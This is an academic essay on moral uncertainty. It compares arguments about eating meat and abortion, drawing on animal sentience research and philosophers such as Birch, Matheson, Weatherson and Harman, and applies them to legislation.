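In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which several hundred others have since signed. The signatories agree that there is strong scientific support for thinking that other mammals and birds have conscious experiences. They see at least a realistic possibility that all vertebrates, including fish, and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, have them too. They think it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

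The declaration is a statement of opinion, and it concerns consciousness, which is slightly broader than sentience, since an animal might see colours without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. But researchers have also looked for signs that animals feel pain rather than merely react to injury. In one experiment, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, which suggests that lameness hurts and that the birds were treating themselves. This matters in practice because most of the land animals people eat are chickens.

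The evidence for fish is weaker but still considerable. When researchers injected acid into the lips of trout, the fish rocked from side to side, rubbed their lips on the gravel and were slow to start eating again. Morphine reduced these effects. Sceptics such as the neuroscientist James Rose reply that fish have no developed cortex, so they can respond to damage without being aware of it.

The evidence for sentience varies widely among invertebrates. In 2021, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed about 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. They used eight criteria, such as whether an animal tends its wounds and whether it will accept an injury for a large enough reward. They found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses, strong evidence in true crabs, and less in lobsters and shrimps, partly because scientists have studied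 them less. Parliament extended its animal welfare law to all these groups in 2022. Bees will cross a surface hot enough to harm them if the sugar solution on the other side is sweet enough, but scientists have hardly studied most other insects, including several farmed for food.

In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 89% thought that cats are conscious, 65% that fish are, and 35% that flies are. Philosophers aren't experts on flies, but the figures show how quickly confidence falls from mammals to fish to insects. A cautious person can be nearly certain that a pig is conscious, fairly confident that a trout is, and very unsure about a cricket.

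### One standard for both

Someone who extends caution to fish and lobsters may have to extend it to fetuses much earlier in pregnancy than she expects. Abbate makes this argument against the animal rights theorist Gary Francione in *Adventures in Moral Consistency*. Francione accepts that fetuses are probably sentient in the second and third trimesters, but thinks they are unlikely to be in the first because they don't yet have a working cortex. Yet he calls lobsters, which have no cortex, "clearly sentient". He also avoids stepping on insects and eating clams, in case they are sentient.

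Francione infers that fish and lobsters are sentient from the way they react to injury and from general similarities between their nervous systems and ours. Abbate argues that a fetus of eight weeks meets the same standard. It has pain receptors, a spinal cord, a brainstem and a thalamus in simple form, and it responds to a needle. She concludes that anyone who gives lobsters the benefit of the doubt should give it to such a fetus. She thinks a woman who doesn't want to be pregnant should try to have an abortion before eight weeks, but she doesn't infer that all later abortions are wrong.

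Abbate is right that anyone who requires a cortex for sentience in fetuses must also require one in lobsters. But reacting to a needle is weak evidence in either case, because a spinal cord can produce such a reaction on its own. The best evidence that crabs and octopuses are sentient is that they learn from injuries, protect wounds and weigh pain against rewards, which a simple reflex can't explain. Nobody has observed anything like this in an eight-week fetus. A person can therefore apply the same standard to both and still treat them differently. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a fetus in the womb has no chance to show that it would accept pain to get food, but its nervous system at eight weeks gives little reason to think it could make that trade.

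Birch proposes a common standard in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to work out what might harm the being and what could protect it. Decision-makers should then consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. Birch thinks scientists can say which beings are candidates, but ordinary citizens should help decide what is proportionate, for example in citizens' assemblies, because that judgment involves values as well as facts.

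He counts octopuses, crabs and insects as candidates for sentience, along with human fetuses from about the start of the second trimester. An embryo in its first two weeks doesn't qualify, since it has no nervous system. Someone who adopted his standard would have reasons to be careful about farmed animals but no sentience-based reason to avoid an abortion at ten weeks, which is roughly the position that vegetarians who support abortion rights want to hold.

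Birch is mainly concerned with preventing suffering, so being a sentience candidate doesn't give an animal or a fetus a right to life. A proportionate precaution might be pain relief for a fetus during surgery, or a quicker method of killing crabs. His standard supports vegetarianism only if eating meat is too unimportant to justify the suffering it causes, or if killing a sentient being is itself wrong.

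Insects are the hardest test of the reply. If even a small chance of sentience calls for caution about crickets, it also calls for caution about a fetus at fourteen weeks, which has at least a comparable claim to the benefit of the doubt. A vegetarian could answer that avoiding crickets is easy, because she can eat lentils, whereas caution about the fetus would require a woman to go through months of pregnancy. But then she is separating the two cases by how burdensome caution is, not by sentience. She could also drop insects from her list, though she would have to admit that a chance of sentience can be too small to matter.

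### Doubts about the criterion itself

No discovery about the subplate or the brains of crabs will settle whether moral status depends on sentience. Many people think that a human embryo matters because it is human, because of what it could become, or because it has a valuable future. Anyone unsure whether these views are right still faces a moral risk, even if she knows the embryo feels nothing.

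Suppose a woman has 80% credence that moral status depends on sentience, 15% that human nature, potential or a valuable human future is enough, and 5% that moral status requires something more demanding, such as rational thought. Suppose also that each view gives full moral status to the beings it includes. Her credence that various beings have full moral status would then be as follows, using illustrative figures for the chance that each is sentient.

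| Being | Chance it is sentient | Status because of sentience | Status for other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus at 10 weeks | 1% | 0.8% | 15% | 15.8% |
| Fetus at 20 weeks | 20% | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| Pig | 99% | 79.2% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Cricket | 10% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

Nearly all of her credence that a ten-week fetus has full moral status comes from views on which sentience is irrelevant. If scientists proved that the fetus feels nothing, that credence would fall only from 15.8% to 15%.

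These numbers can change what the woman should do. In the earlier example, she had 60% credence in Thomson's violinist argument, and abortion was the better choice only if her credence in the fetus's full moral status was below 15%. At 15.8%, she should narrowly prefer to continue the pregnancy. If she lowers her credence in the views based on human nature, potential and a valuable future from 15% to 5%, and moves the difference to the view that requires rational thought, her credence in the fetus's full moral status falls to 5.8%. Abortion is then the better choice even if she gives no credence to Thomson's argument, since the expected wrong is 58 and her burden is 60.

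A defender of the reply will therefore argue that these other views deserve very little credence. Colb and Dorf think it is arbitrary to favour a being merely because it belongs to our species. Potential is also a doubtful basis for rights, since a medical student is a potential doctor but may not yet prescribe drugs. And if people believed that embryos had full moral status, they would presumably be much more troubled by how many embryos die naturally.

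But these arguments don't reduce the credence to almost nothing. Marquis's account of killing favours no species and rests on the loss of a future rather than on potential rights. The reply also has difficulty with very premature babies. A baby born at 24 weeks may not yet be able to feel pain or experience anything else, but hardly anyone would conclude that killing it painlessly wrongs nobody. People may be relying on the chance that the baby is sentient, or thinking of its parents, but many would feel the same if it were an orphan and definitely felt nothing. If so, they already give some weight to something other than sentience.

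People who eat meat can use the same tactic. A critic of animal ethics who is 99% sure that only rational beings, or only humans, have moral status could say that Harry's doubts about pigs deserve no more attention than a vegetarian's doubts about embryos. If each side may dismiss the views it finds implausible, appealing to moral risk will persuade only people who were already partly convinced.

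Bourget and Chalmers's survey gives some reason to think the two doubts are not equally strong. About 45% of the philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while about 13% thought first-trimester abortion wrong. Their politics may have influenced both answers, as Moller suspects. But 13% is still too many for a vegetarian to treat doubts about early abortion as negligible.

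A better answer to the critic is that nearly everyone already thinks animal suffering matters to some extent. People who would never grant a pig a right to life still think it wrong to burn one for fun. The case against factory farming needs only this belief, the evidence that farmed animals suffer, and the fact that eating something else is a small sacrifice. A fetus doesn't suffer in an early abortion, so the case against early abortion has to rest on a disputed claim about potential, human nature or the loss of a future. This difference holds whether or not one side is more dismissive than the other. However, the argument from suffering is much weaker against eating a pig that lived well and died without pain.

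Weatherson's view would avoid the problem. If only factual doubts call for caution, and sentience is what matters, people should be careful about fish and crabs, which may be sentient, and needn't worry that embryos might matter for some other reason. But this reply works only if the sentience criterion is true, so it can't reassure someone who is unsure of it. It also makes uncertainty largely irrelevant to the case of pigs, whose capacity to suffer is hardly in doubt.

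The scientific side of the reply is strongest for frozen embryos, because no serious researcher thinks that an embryo a few days old can feel. But there are still doubts about whether moral status depends on sentience, and there is no pregnancy to weigh against them. Suppose a couple would gain 2 by having their spare embryos discarded instead of paying for storage, and that destroying them would be a wrong of 1,000 if embryos have full moral status. The couple would pass the expected-value test only if they were more than 99.8% sure that embryos lack that status. Few people who have thought about the question are that sure, though the couple could reasonably put the wrong much lower if nobody was ever going to carry the embryos.

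## Accepting both conclusions or rejecting both

The replies from costs and from sentience are meant to justify treating the two cases differently, but other philosophers treat them alike. Jonathan Matheson defends a principle of caution that counts against both eating meat and abortion, while Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman think moral doubt by itself counts against neither.

### Vlad and the car crusher

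In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, Matheson (2021) proposes a rule for people who have considered whether an act is right. Such a person should not do the act if she ought either to believe that it is a serious moral wrong or to suspend judgment about whether it is, and she also knows that refraining would not be wrong.

In Matheson's main example, Vlad is trying out the car crusher at a junkyard when his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the car he has just loaded. Another friend, Marco, says he is quite sure the girl isn't in there. Vlad can't tell who is right, and he knows there is nothing wrong with waiting. If he crushes the car without checking, he acts wrongly even if it is empty. Matheson adds that a second operator who knew the car was empty could permissibly crush it, so the same act can be wrong for one person and permissible for another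 because of what each knows.

This principle is less strict than Ted Lockhart's rule of choosing the act most likely to be permissible. If one act is 89% likely to be permissible and another 93%, Lockhart's rule requires the second. Matheson's principle allows either, because someone who is justifiably 89% confident that an act is permissible need not suspend judgment about it. Matheson's principle also does not address choices in which every option is morally doubtful.

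The principle depends on how confident people ought to be, so it could apply even to Martha, who is almost sure that she may eat steak, and Agnes, who is almost sure that she may have an abortion. Matheson thinks that disagreement among experts should make them both much less confident.

### Divided experts

Nearly all dentists recommend flossing, so a person can reasonably believe that it is good for her teeth without studying the evidence. But experts are divided over whether to tax beef. Matheson thinks that anyone who knows this should suspend judgment about the tax, even if she has a view of her own, because equally qualified people have looked at the same evidence and disagreed. He compares her to someone who knows that ten reliable sources are evenly split over whether a conference deadline has passed. If she happens to meet one who says it hasn't, she still shouldn't believe it.

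Intelligent and well-informed people also disagree about whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but hardly anybody thinks it is wrong to eat something else. Matheson concludes that eating meat is wrong in most circumstances. He applies the same reasoning to abortion, except where people also dispute whether continuing the pregnancy is permissible, such as when the woman's life is in danger. Neither argument requires a theory of the rights of animals or fetuses. But both depend on the current state of the debate, and Matheson accepts that abortion could become permissible in most circumstances if experts came to agree that it was. He suggests this may happen fairly soon.

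In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of academic philosophers, only a small minority thought early abortion wrong, while opinion about eating meat was almost evenly divided. Someone who treated these philosophers as the relevant experts would have to suspend judgment about meat but could believe that early abortion is permissible. Matheson's principle would then separate the two cases without any appeal to sentience or the burdens of pregnancy.

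An opponent of abortion could reply that the survey reflects philosophers' politics more than their expertise. Matheson allows for this reply, since he thinks a person can discount others' opinions if she has a justified explanation of why they are mistaken. But vegetarians can likewise explain the opposing view by saying that most philosophers who defend eating meat enjoy it. The survey also didn't ask whether eating meat is a *serious* wrong, and the principle applies only to doubts about serious wrongs.

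### Donations and marriages

Anyone who accepts both conclusions for Matheson's reasons will probably have to accept others. Informed people disagree about whether it is seriously wrong for a typical person in a rich country not to give more to charity, but few think it would be wrong for her to give more. The principle therefore requires her to keep giving until it becomes controversial whether another donation would be wrong. Peter Singer's best-known argument would require people to give until another donation would harm them as much as it helped someone else. Matheson's argument lets people stop sooner, but it still requires most of them to give much more than they do.

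The expected-value test is similarly demanding. Suppose a woman has 10% credence that spending $3,200 on a holiday, instead of donating it, is as bad as leaving a child to drown. If leaving a child to drown is a wrong of 1,000 and the holiday is worth 30 to her, the expected wrong of taking the holiday is 100, so she should donate the money. The same calculation applies to each further $3,200 until the sacrifice would make her worse off by more than 100.

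Weatherson had noticed this combination of demands in his 2002 review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*. He observes that people rarely have moral doubts about eating tofu curry or writing a cheque to Oxfam, but may well have some about eating steak or buying luxuries. Lockhart's rule would therefore require them to eat the tofu and write the cheque. It would also require most women with any doubts about abortion not to have one. Weatherson remarks that such striking consequences might seem enough to refute the rule, but he doesn't rest his case on them or single out abortion as the absurd result.

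According to the review, Lockhart accepted the conclusion about abortion but denied that his rule necessarily required large donations. People have strong obligations to themselves and to those closest to them, so some may think it fairly likely that giving a lot away would be very wrong. This defence is hard to limit to donations, because duties to oneself could also make continuing an unwanted pregnancy morally risky.

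Marriage is a more troubling case. Suppose a society's best moral thinkers are divided over whether interracial marriage is seriously wrong. A man who wants to marry a woman of another race knows that it is permissible to stay single, so under Matheson's principle, he should not marry her. Same-sex relationships raise the same problem, since they are seriously wrong according to some religious views and hardly any moral view requires anyone to have one.

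Matheson offers two responses. The stricter one accepts the result about marriage as regrettable. On this view, people can be victims of their society's bad moral thinking just as they can be victims of its bad politics, and some acts become permissible only once that thinking improves. The more moderate response weakens the principle so that it applies only when refraining requires no significant moral sacrifice from the person. Giving up a marriage clearly requires such a sacrifice, so the man may marry.

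The weaker principle still requires most people to give up meat, and most people in rich countries to donate a good deal more. It counts much less against abortion, because Matheson thinks that using one's body to grow another organism plausibly has a significant moral cost. The change that stops the principle from ruling out the interracial marriage therefore also brings back the reply from costs, now as part of the principle. Only someone who takes the hard line accepts both conclusions in full.

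Even the weaker principle may be too strict. Suppose the man only wants to dance once with a woman of another race and would be almost as happy sitting down. He would lose nothing significant by sitting down, so the principle implies that he should refuse if the experts are divided about such dances. Matheson could answer that it is wrong to turn somebody down because of her race, so refusing isn't a safe option. But the man may not know this if the experts he trusts are divided about race.

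### Abortion opponents who eat meat

Weatherson observes that vegetarians and opponents of abortion are usually on opposite sides of American politics. Critics therefore tend to raise the parallel objection against vegetarians who support abortion rights, but it applies equally to meat-eaters who oppose abortion out of caution.

The parallel doesn't apply to everyone who opposes abortion. Someone who is certain that a fetus has a right to life and a pig doesn't can condemn abortion without appealing to risk. But people who rely on the chance that a fetus is a person need to explain why eating pork is worth the risk that pigs matter morally.

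They might say that a pig is much less likely than a fetus to have full moral status. Suppose a man has 50% credence that a fetus has this status and only 1% that a pig does, and counts killing a being with it as a wrong of 1,000. Abortion then has an expected wrong of 500, and killing the pig has an expected wrong of 10. If the pork gives him extra pleasure worth only 2, he should still eat something else. He would have to be more than 99.8% sure that pigs lack full moral status before the pleasure outweighed the expected wrong.

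He could also say that killing a pig would be a much smaller wrong even if pigs mattered. If it were a wrong of 100, the expected wrong would be 1 and he could eat the pork. This reply works better for a pig that had a good life than for one from a factory farm, because he probably already believes it is wrong to make animals suffer for little reason. If he has 50% credence that buying factory-farmed pork is a wrong of just 10, the expected wrong is 5, which is again more than his pleasure.

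Catholic teaching raises a version of this question. The Catechism permits people to use animals for food but also says that making them suffer or die needlessly is contrary to human dignity. A Catholic can deny that the case for a pig's right to life is strong enough to count as "probable" in the traditional sense, but she would still have to consider whether a person with plenty of other food needs the pork. Charles Camosy avoids this problem because he opposes both abortion and factory farming.

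### Why Weatherson thinks only Carla is reckless

Rejecting both conclusions means explaining why moral risks differ from ordinary ones. Weatherson begins with Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser. She reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener, then remembers that she recently kept arsenic in one like it. She is fairly sure she threw the arsenic out. The bottle does contain sweetener, but Weatherson agrees that using it would be seriously wrong. Martha and Agnes could also each avoid a small chance of doing something terrible, but Weatherson thinks their resemblance to Carla is misleading.

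He first considers the simplest principle that would condemn all three women, which is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle, sure that eating tofu is permissible, and almost sure that eating steak is too. She can then work out that eating steak is wrong, because it might be wrong. But then she can't be almost sure that it is permissible. To be consistent, she would have to be certain either that eating steak is permissible or that it is wrong, even though it is reasonable to be uncertain about a hard moral question.

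Matheson's principle seems to escape this argument, because it says that an act is wrong if it might be a *serious* wrong. Martha can conclude that eating steak would be wrong because it is risky, and still be unsure whether it is a serious wrong for some other reason. Weatherson expects defenders to keep finding new principles of this kind. Rather than refute each one, he argues that Martha is less like Carla than like Bob, who is choosing whether to visit an art gallery.

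In Weatherson's example, Bob is almost sure that a person's welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. He has some doubt because a colleague he respects thinks that appreciating beauty is also part of welfare, whether or not one enjoys it. Bob doesn't enjoy paintings and has nothing more to learn from them. He could stop at the gallery on his way home with almost no inconvenience, but he takes a slightly shorter route instead. Weatherson stipulates that Bob is right about welfare, and thinks his choice is perfectly rational.

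By contrast, a man baking a cake for himself would be irrational to use Carla's bottle, because he would be risking his health, which is part of his welfare. Bob risks missing something that might have been part of his welfare but isn't.

Weatherson also asks what could motivate Bob to go. Bob expects neither pleasure nor learning, so he would have to want his own welfare, whatever that turned out to be. Weatherson finds this odd, because sensible people instead want things like health and friends. Similarly, Martha doesn't value the cow's life more than her dinner, and the example stipulates that she doesn't have to. Only a desire to avoid wrongdoing as such could motivate her to turn down the steak.

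The philosopher Michael Smith calls this kind of motive a fetish. A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't need the further thought that saving children is right. Weatherson concludes that a person who avoided moral risk for its own sake would be badly motivated, so taking such risks can't be wrong.

Weatherson had used the same idea in his review of Lockhart. Jane is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a stranger on the subway convinces her that morality requires equal concern for everyone. She now believes she ought to visit whichever patient most needs company. She visits her friend anyway and feels a little guilty. Jane has broken Lockhart's rule, but out of affection for her friend, and Weatherson sees nothing to criticise in her action.

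### Sepielli's reply

Sepielli (2016) answers the charge in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* by arguing that Martha needn't be thinking about wrongness at all. If she has some credence that the cow's interests matter, those interests can move her directly, though less strongly than if she were certain. People often act on possibilities they don't fully believe in. Someone may drive to a shop because it might be open, and she still wants the groceries.

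When someone asks Martha why she isn't having the steak, she may well say that eating it might be wrong. Sepielli thinks this shows only how people explain themselves. If she said "because of the cow", her friends would assume she was convinced that cows matter, so she mentions her doubt to avoid misleading them.

She might also want to avoid something more specific than wrongdoing, such as murder. Weatherson accepts that it isn't fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair, but he thinks such reasons are often weak. Sepielli replies that a chance of committing something like murder is not a weak reason.

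Even if Martha does care about morality as such, Smith's complaint was only about people who care about nothing else. Sepielli sees nothing wrong with someone who helps her friends out of affection when she is confident about what matters, and thinks about right and wrong when she isn't. Her alternative when unsure is to pick an option without any guidance, which hardly seems better motivated. He also doubts that a bad motive could show that a principle is false, since people can do the right thing for bad reasons.

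None of this commits Sepielli to the conclusions about Martha and Agnes. He agrees with Weatherson that "this might be wrong" doesn't by itself imply "don't do it", because one also needs to know how wrong the act might be and what reasons there are to do it.

Matheson replies to Weatherson that if taking a large moral risk is itself wrong, then someone who avoids an act because it is too risky is responding to what makes it wrong, which is not a fetish. The conclusion follows, but the reply assumes that moral risk can make an act wrong, which Weatherson denies.

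To support that assumption, Matheson describes Trina, whose employer pays for her travel. The airline refunds her return fare as compensation for a dreadful journey. She and a friend agree on all the facts but disagree about whether she may still claim the fare from her employer. Matheson thinks she should not claim it while she is in doubt. Many people will agree, but so can Weatherson. Trina may be worried that the claim would be dishonest, and he accepts this as a respectable motive.

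### Guidance for people in doubt

Sepielli thinks moral doubts matter mainly because people need some way to decide while they have them. It doesn't help Martha to hear that she may eat the steak if eating steak is permissible.

Weatherson replies that theories of moral uncertainty have the same problem, because they disagree with each other. He imagines someone choosing between three options while unsure which of three moral theories is true. Her credences and the theories' verdicts give these results:

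| Option | Chance that it is permissible | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | −8 |
| C | 50% | −7 |
| D | 40% | −1 |

(His paper prints −2 for D, but his figures add up to −1.) Lockhart's original rule recommends B, and the expected-value test recommends D. She is unsure which to follow, so she decides to avoid any option that either ranks last, which leaves C. Neither theory recommends C, and she has wrongly dismissed a better fourth option as horrible. Weatherson argues that every theory must at some point require people to follow a standard they may doubt, and that this standard might as well be about what really matters.

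This shows that no principle can guide a person through every possible doubt, but guidance about a particular doubt may still be useful. The two theories agree about Harry's dinner as long as his credence that eating meat is gravely wrong is high enough and he sees no moral risk in the vegetarian dish.

### Harman's argument from blame

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects both conclusions for a different reason. She starts from the principle that people are to blame for an act only if, given their whole state of mind, they should not have done it. If people's moral beliefs help to determine what they should do, then someone who is certain that a terrible act is required should do it, and isn't to blame. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. She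 thinks he is plainly to blame. She concludes that what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is true, and that their moral doubts make no difference.

Another of Harman's examples resembles Matheson's case of interracial marriage. A father has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Under the expected-value test, he should break his promise if he thinks the possible wrong is serious enough. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that Sue would be right to resent him if he refused, even if she knew he was only being cautious.

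The example is less of a problem for Matheson, who could say that the father has no good reason to suspend judgment about women drivers. In a later chapter on Harman's criticisms, Sepielli (2017) similarly holds that what matters is how probable the evidence makes a moral view, which can be very different from how confident a person feels. Max may be certain of his view of loyalty, but his evidence doesn't support it.

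Harman had anticipated this. If people can be justified in believing moral claims on others' word, then Max could be justified too, provided everyone he trusted had taught him the same thing. She would still blame him, but Gideon Rosen, who excuses the Hittite lord for owning slaves, presumably would not. Her argument therefore depends on the older dispute about whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing, and people who side with Rosen have no reason to accept her conclusion.

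Harman's view also implies that if eating meat is wrong, an honest belief that it is permissible does not excuse the people who do it. She says that a 30% credence that an act was wrong is no defence for someone who knew they had a permissible alternative.

### When caution is free

People who reject both conclusions in this way must also say that moral doubt gives no reason for caution even when caution requires no sacrifice. Moller's case of Frank is awkward for them, since Frank could have done a little more paperwork to avoid what four of his ten advisers considered a moral catastrophe.

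Weatherson thinks other features of the case explain why Frank seems reckless. A dean has a duty to take his committee seriously, whatever his own view. And if four sensible people are horrified by a plan, they probably know something about its effects that he doesn't, in which case he is taking an ordinary factual risk. So Weatherson changes the example so that everyone agrees about exactly what the plan will do and whom it will affect, and the four objectors are followers of Kant who think it violates Kant's basic principle of morality. In this version, Weatherson doesn't think Frank should care about their objection at all.

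Many people will agree, because the dispute has become so abstract. Doubts about eating animals are rarely that abstract. Suppose a restaurant offers Martha a beef burger and a plant burger that cost the same and taste the same to her. She knows how the cow lived and died, and thinks there is a 40% chance that killing it for food is seriously wrong. On Weatherson's view, if eating beef is in fact permissible, this gives her no reason to choose the plant burger. He admits that his position isn't particularly intuitive, and this case makes it look worse than Frank's does.

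Weatherson does criticise someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway. If eating meat is permissible, she has done nothing wrong, but she is still a hypocrite who would give up her principles for a tastier lunch. He denies that this applies to Martha, because having some credence that an act is worse isn't the same as believing that it is. A woman can, for example, become slightly less sure that her brother is innocent of a crime without valuing him any less. But credences change gradually. On this view, someone who slowly comes to doubt that eating meat is permissible would not be open to criticism until her doubt became a belief that it is wrong, and would then be a hypocrite the next time she ate it.

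Sepielli also argues that people seem to have a reason to think harder about difficult moral questions because they are unsure of the answers. Weatherson agrees that such thinking is worthwhile and describes it as a way of putting one's values in order. Sepielli replies that this explains at most why people with mistaken views should think further, since they might correct those views. Martha and Agnes were right about meat and abortion by stipulation, so if their doubts never counted for anything, it is hard to see why either should have read the philosophical literature before making up her mind.

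## From a private choice to a law

If Agnes decides that her doubts are a reason to continue her pregnancy, it doesn't follow that the law should make other women do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* notes that even if abortion is wrong, it remains an open question whether the law should restrict it. A contributor to Daily Nous' *The Professional Status of "Pro-Life" Positions on Abortion* (2020) adds that the state can be right to ban an act that isn't immoral. Driving on the left isn't immoral in itself, for example, but France has good reason to forbid it.

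### Moller's legislator

Moller thinks that when a woman makes her own choice, almost all the moral risk lies in having an abortion. A legislator faces moral risk either way, because keeping abortion legal may permit a grave wrong, while banning it may impose enormous burdens on other people for no good reason, which would also be deeply wrong.

A man who gives a kidney to a stranger loses a kidney, but nobody has done anything wrong. If the government takes it from him by force, he suffers the same physical loss and the government has also wronged him. Forcing a burden on someone can therefore be a serious wrong, even if nobody would have done anything wrong had he chosen to bear it.

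Moller says people shouldn't assume his argument extends to law, but he doesn't conclude that a ban would be wrong. The moral risks on each side can also be very unequal. A legislator who is nearly certain that fetuses have a right to life will see much more risk in allowing abortion than in banning it. A government that permits abortion doesn't itself kill anyone, and allowing a wrong is usually less serious than committing one. But this would be a poor excuse if fetuses are persons, since protecting people from being killed is one of a government's main duties.

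### Adding coercion to the test

For a private choice, the expected-value test tells a person to abstain when *pW* > *c* + *qG*. To apply the test to a ban, let *c* be the burden on the people the law restricts, *U* the wrong of imposing that burden without justification, and *u* the legislator's credence that the ban would be unjustified. The ban passes when

*pW* > *c* + *qG* + *uU*.

The new term represents the wrong done to people by forcing them to bear the burden, as in the kidney case, so it does not count the burden twice. For simplicity, we can assume that the ban is unjustified only if the act is permissible. In reality *u* could be higher, because some wrong acts should not be illegal.

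In the earlier example, a woman with 10% credence that abortion is a wrong of 1,000 should continue her pregnancy, by 100 to 60. Suppose a legislator has the same credences and thinks that needlessly forcing a woman through pregnancy is a wrong of 100, a tenth as bad as killing a person. The legislator has 90% credence that abortion is not wrong and that a ban would therefore force women through pregnancy needlessly. This adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the 60 against a ban, so the ban fails by 150 to 100.

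Meat from animals that lived well and meat from factory farms need separate calculations, because buying meat might do good by causing more animals to exist, but only if their lives are good. Suppose a legislator has 10% credence that buying any meat is a wrong of 100 units. The legislator also has 10% credence in a view on which buying meat does 60 units of good if the animals lived well and 60 units of harm if they came from a factory farm. A meat meal is worth 2 units to the diner, and needlessly preventing him from having it is a wrong of 4 units.

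| What the law would ban | Expected wrong of the act | Case against abstaining | Added for coercion | Private choice | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 100 | 60 | 90 | Abstain | Fails |
| Factory-farmed meat | 16 | 2 | 3.2 | Abstain | Passes |
| Meat from well-treated animals | 10 | 8 | 3.6 | Abstain | Fails |

The first row is for one pregnancy and the others are for one meal, so figures can be compared only within a row. The private test gives the same answer in all three rows, but only the ban on factory farming still passes when the extra term is added.

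A ban on all meat would cover both of the last two rows. If nine out of ten meat meals came from factory farms, this ban would be better than no law by 95.6 for every ten meals, mostly because it would end factory farming. A ban on factory farming alone would do slightly better, at 97.2. A legislator with these credences should therefore rank the narrower ban first, the total ban second and no law last.

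This does not rule out a ban on abortion. With these figures, a woman should continue her pregnancy if her credence that abortion is wrong is above 6%, while a legislator needs about 14.5% to support a ban. If wrongly forcing a woman through pregnancy is half as bad as killing a person, the legislator's threshold rises to about 37%. Many opponents of abortion are more confident than that, but they can then rely on their belief that abortion is wrong and have little need for an argument from doubt.

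### Who would bear the burden

Most legislators will never face an unwanted pregnancy, and people easily underestimate burdens they will never bear. A ban on factory farming would burden nearly everyone who eats meat, probably including most of the legislators who voted for it, so in this respect it is more like Harry's own choice.

A law against eating animals would burden some people more than others. Farmers and slaughterhouse workers could lose their livelihoods, and higher food prices would hurt poor households most. The government could pay them compensation. Under an abortion ban, it could also pay a pregnant woman's medical bills and lost wages, but it couldn't carry the pregnancy for her.

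A law also has to apply to people in very different circumstances. The philosopher Maitzen argues that while nobody knows whether a fetus is a person, we should regard the typical abortion as impermissible. His argument relies partly on the couple's responsibility for the conception, and he leaves atypical abortions aside. A woman considering this argument knows how she became pregnant, but a state enforcing an abortion ban would have to question women about sex and contraception or else apply the ban to women the argument doesn't cover. Inspectors would enforce a ban on factory farming by visiting businesses rather than asking people about their private lives.

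A ban may also prevent fewer of the acts it forbids than its supporters hope. When abortion is banned, some women travel or order pills, so the ban burdens them without preventing their abortions. Similarly, if a country closed its factory farms and imported the same kind of meat, its farmers would lose their businesses and just as many animals might suffer abroad.

### Uncertainty as a reason to compromise

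Philosophers and lawyers were applying arguments from uncertainty to abortion policy long before Moller wrote. He cites Pfeiffer's *Abortion policy and the argument from uncertainty* (1985) and Arthur Kuflik's "Morality and Compromise" (1979). In compromise as Kuflik conceives it, each side acknowledges that the other's view is reasonable and insists on the same recognition for its own.

Ziegler (2018) traces how American supporters of abortion rights argued from uncertainty, and how this influenced the Supreme Court from *Roe v. Wade* onwards. In *Roe* (1973), the justices declined to decide when life begins and held that Texas could not override a woman's rights by adopting one theory on the question. Opponents of abortion have also appealed to uncertainty. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, so states may now base abortion restrictions on a theory of when life begins.

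A 1982 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, *Leave the abortion compromise alone*, argues that neither side should use legal compulsion, at least before the fetus could survive outside the womb, because Americans are so far from agreement. The same argument would count against a ban on meat. But disagreement alone can't rule out a law, because Americans also disagreed deeply about slavery before the Civil War.

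In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, May (2005) denies that doubt alone gives anyone a reason to compromise. His example is Jane, a politician who wants abortion to be legal for any reason in the first two trimesters and publicly funded. George Sher argues that people in Jane's position must admit they could be mistaken, which may give them reason to accommodate their opponents. Sher proposes keeping abortion legal but ending public funding.

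May replies that the compromise could be just as mistaken as Jane's original policy. Jane would give up something she thinks is right without becoming more certain that she is right. She may still have practical reasons to compromise, such as winning votes or preventing violence.

Moller takes May to mean that politicians can ignore moral risk. May's view is probably less extreme, because he says Jane should choose the policy best supported by all the relevant considerations, "including considerations of the various risks involved." He doesn't say whether these risks include the risk of moral error. If they do, the chance that a ban would wrong women, or that a permissive law would allow killings, helps determine which policy is best. May would then be denying only that Jane has a further reason to move towards her opponents after taking these risks into account.

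He is right that a middle position isn't automatically safer. A twelve-week limit allows most abortions, so it does little to protect embryos if they are persons, and it still forces some women to stay pregnant. But a middle option can be the safest choice, as drug A is for Jill's patient. Generous support for parents, for example, could reduce the number of abortions without forcing anyone to continue a pregnancy.

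German law takes another middle option by making abortion in the first three months illegal but exempt from punishment. Waligore discusses the philosopher Véronique Zanetti's claim that this is the classic example of a genuine moral compromise. It lets the state express its doubts about abortion while imposing much less on women than an enforced ban would. Waligore objects that some people may have no reason to want the social peace that such compromises are meant to secure. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person may well be one of them.

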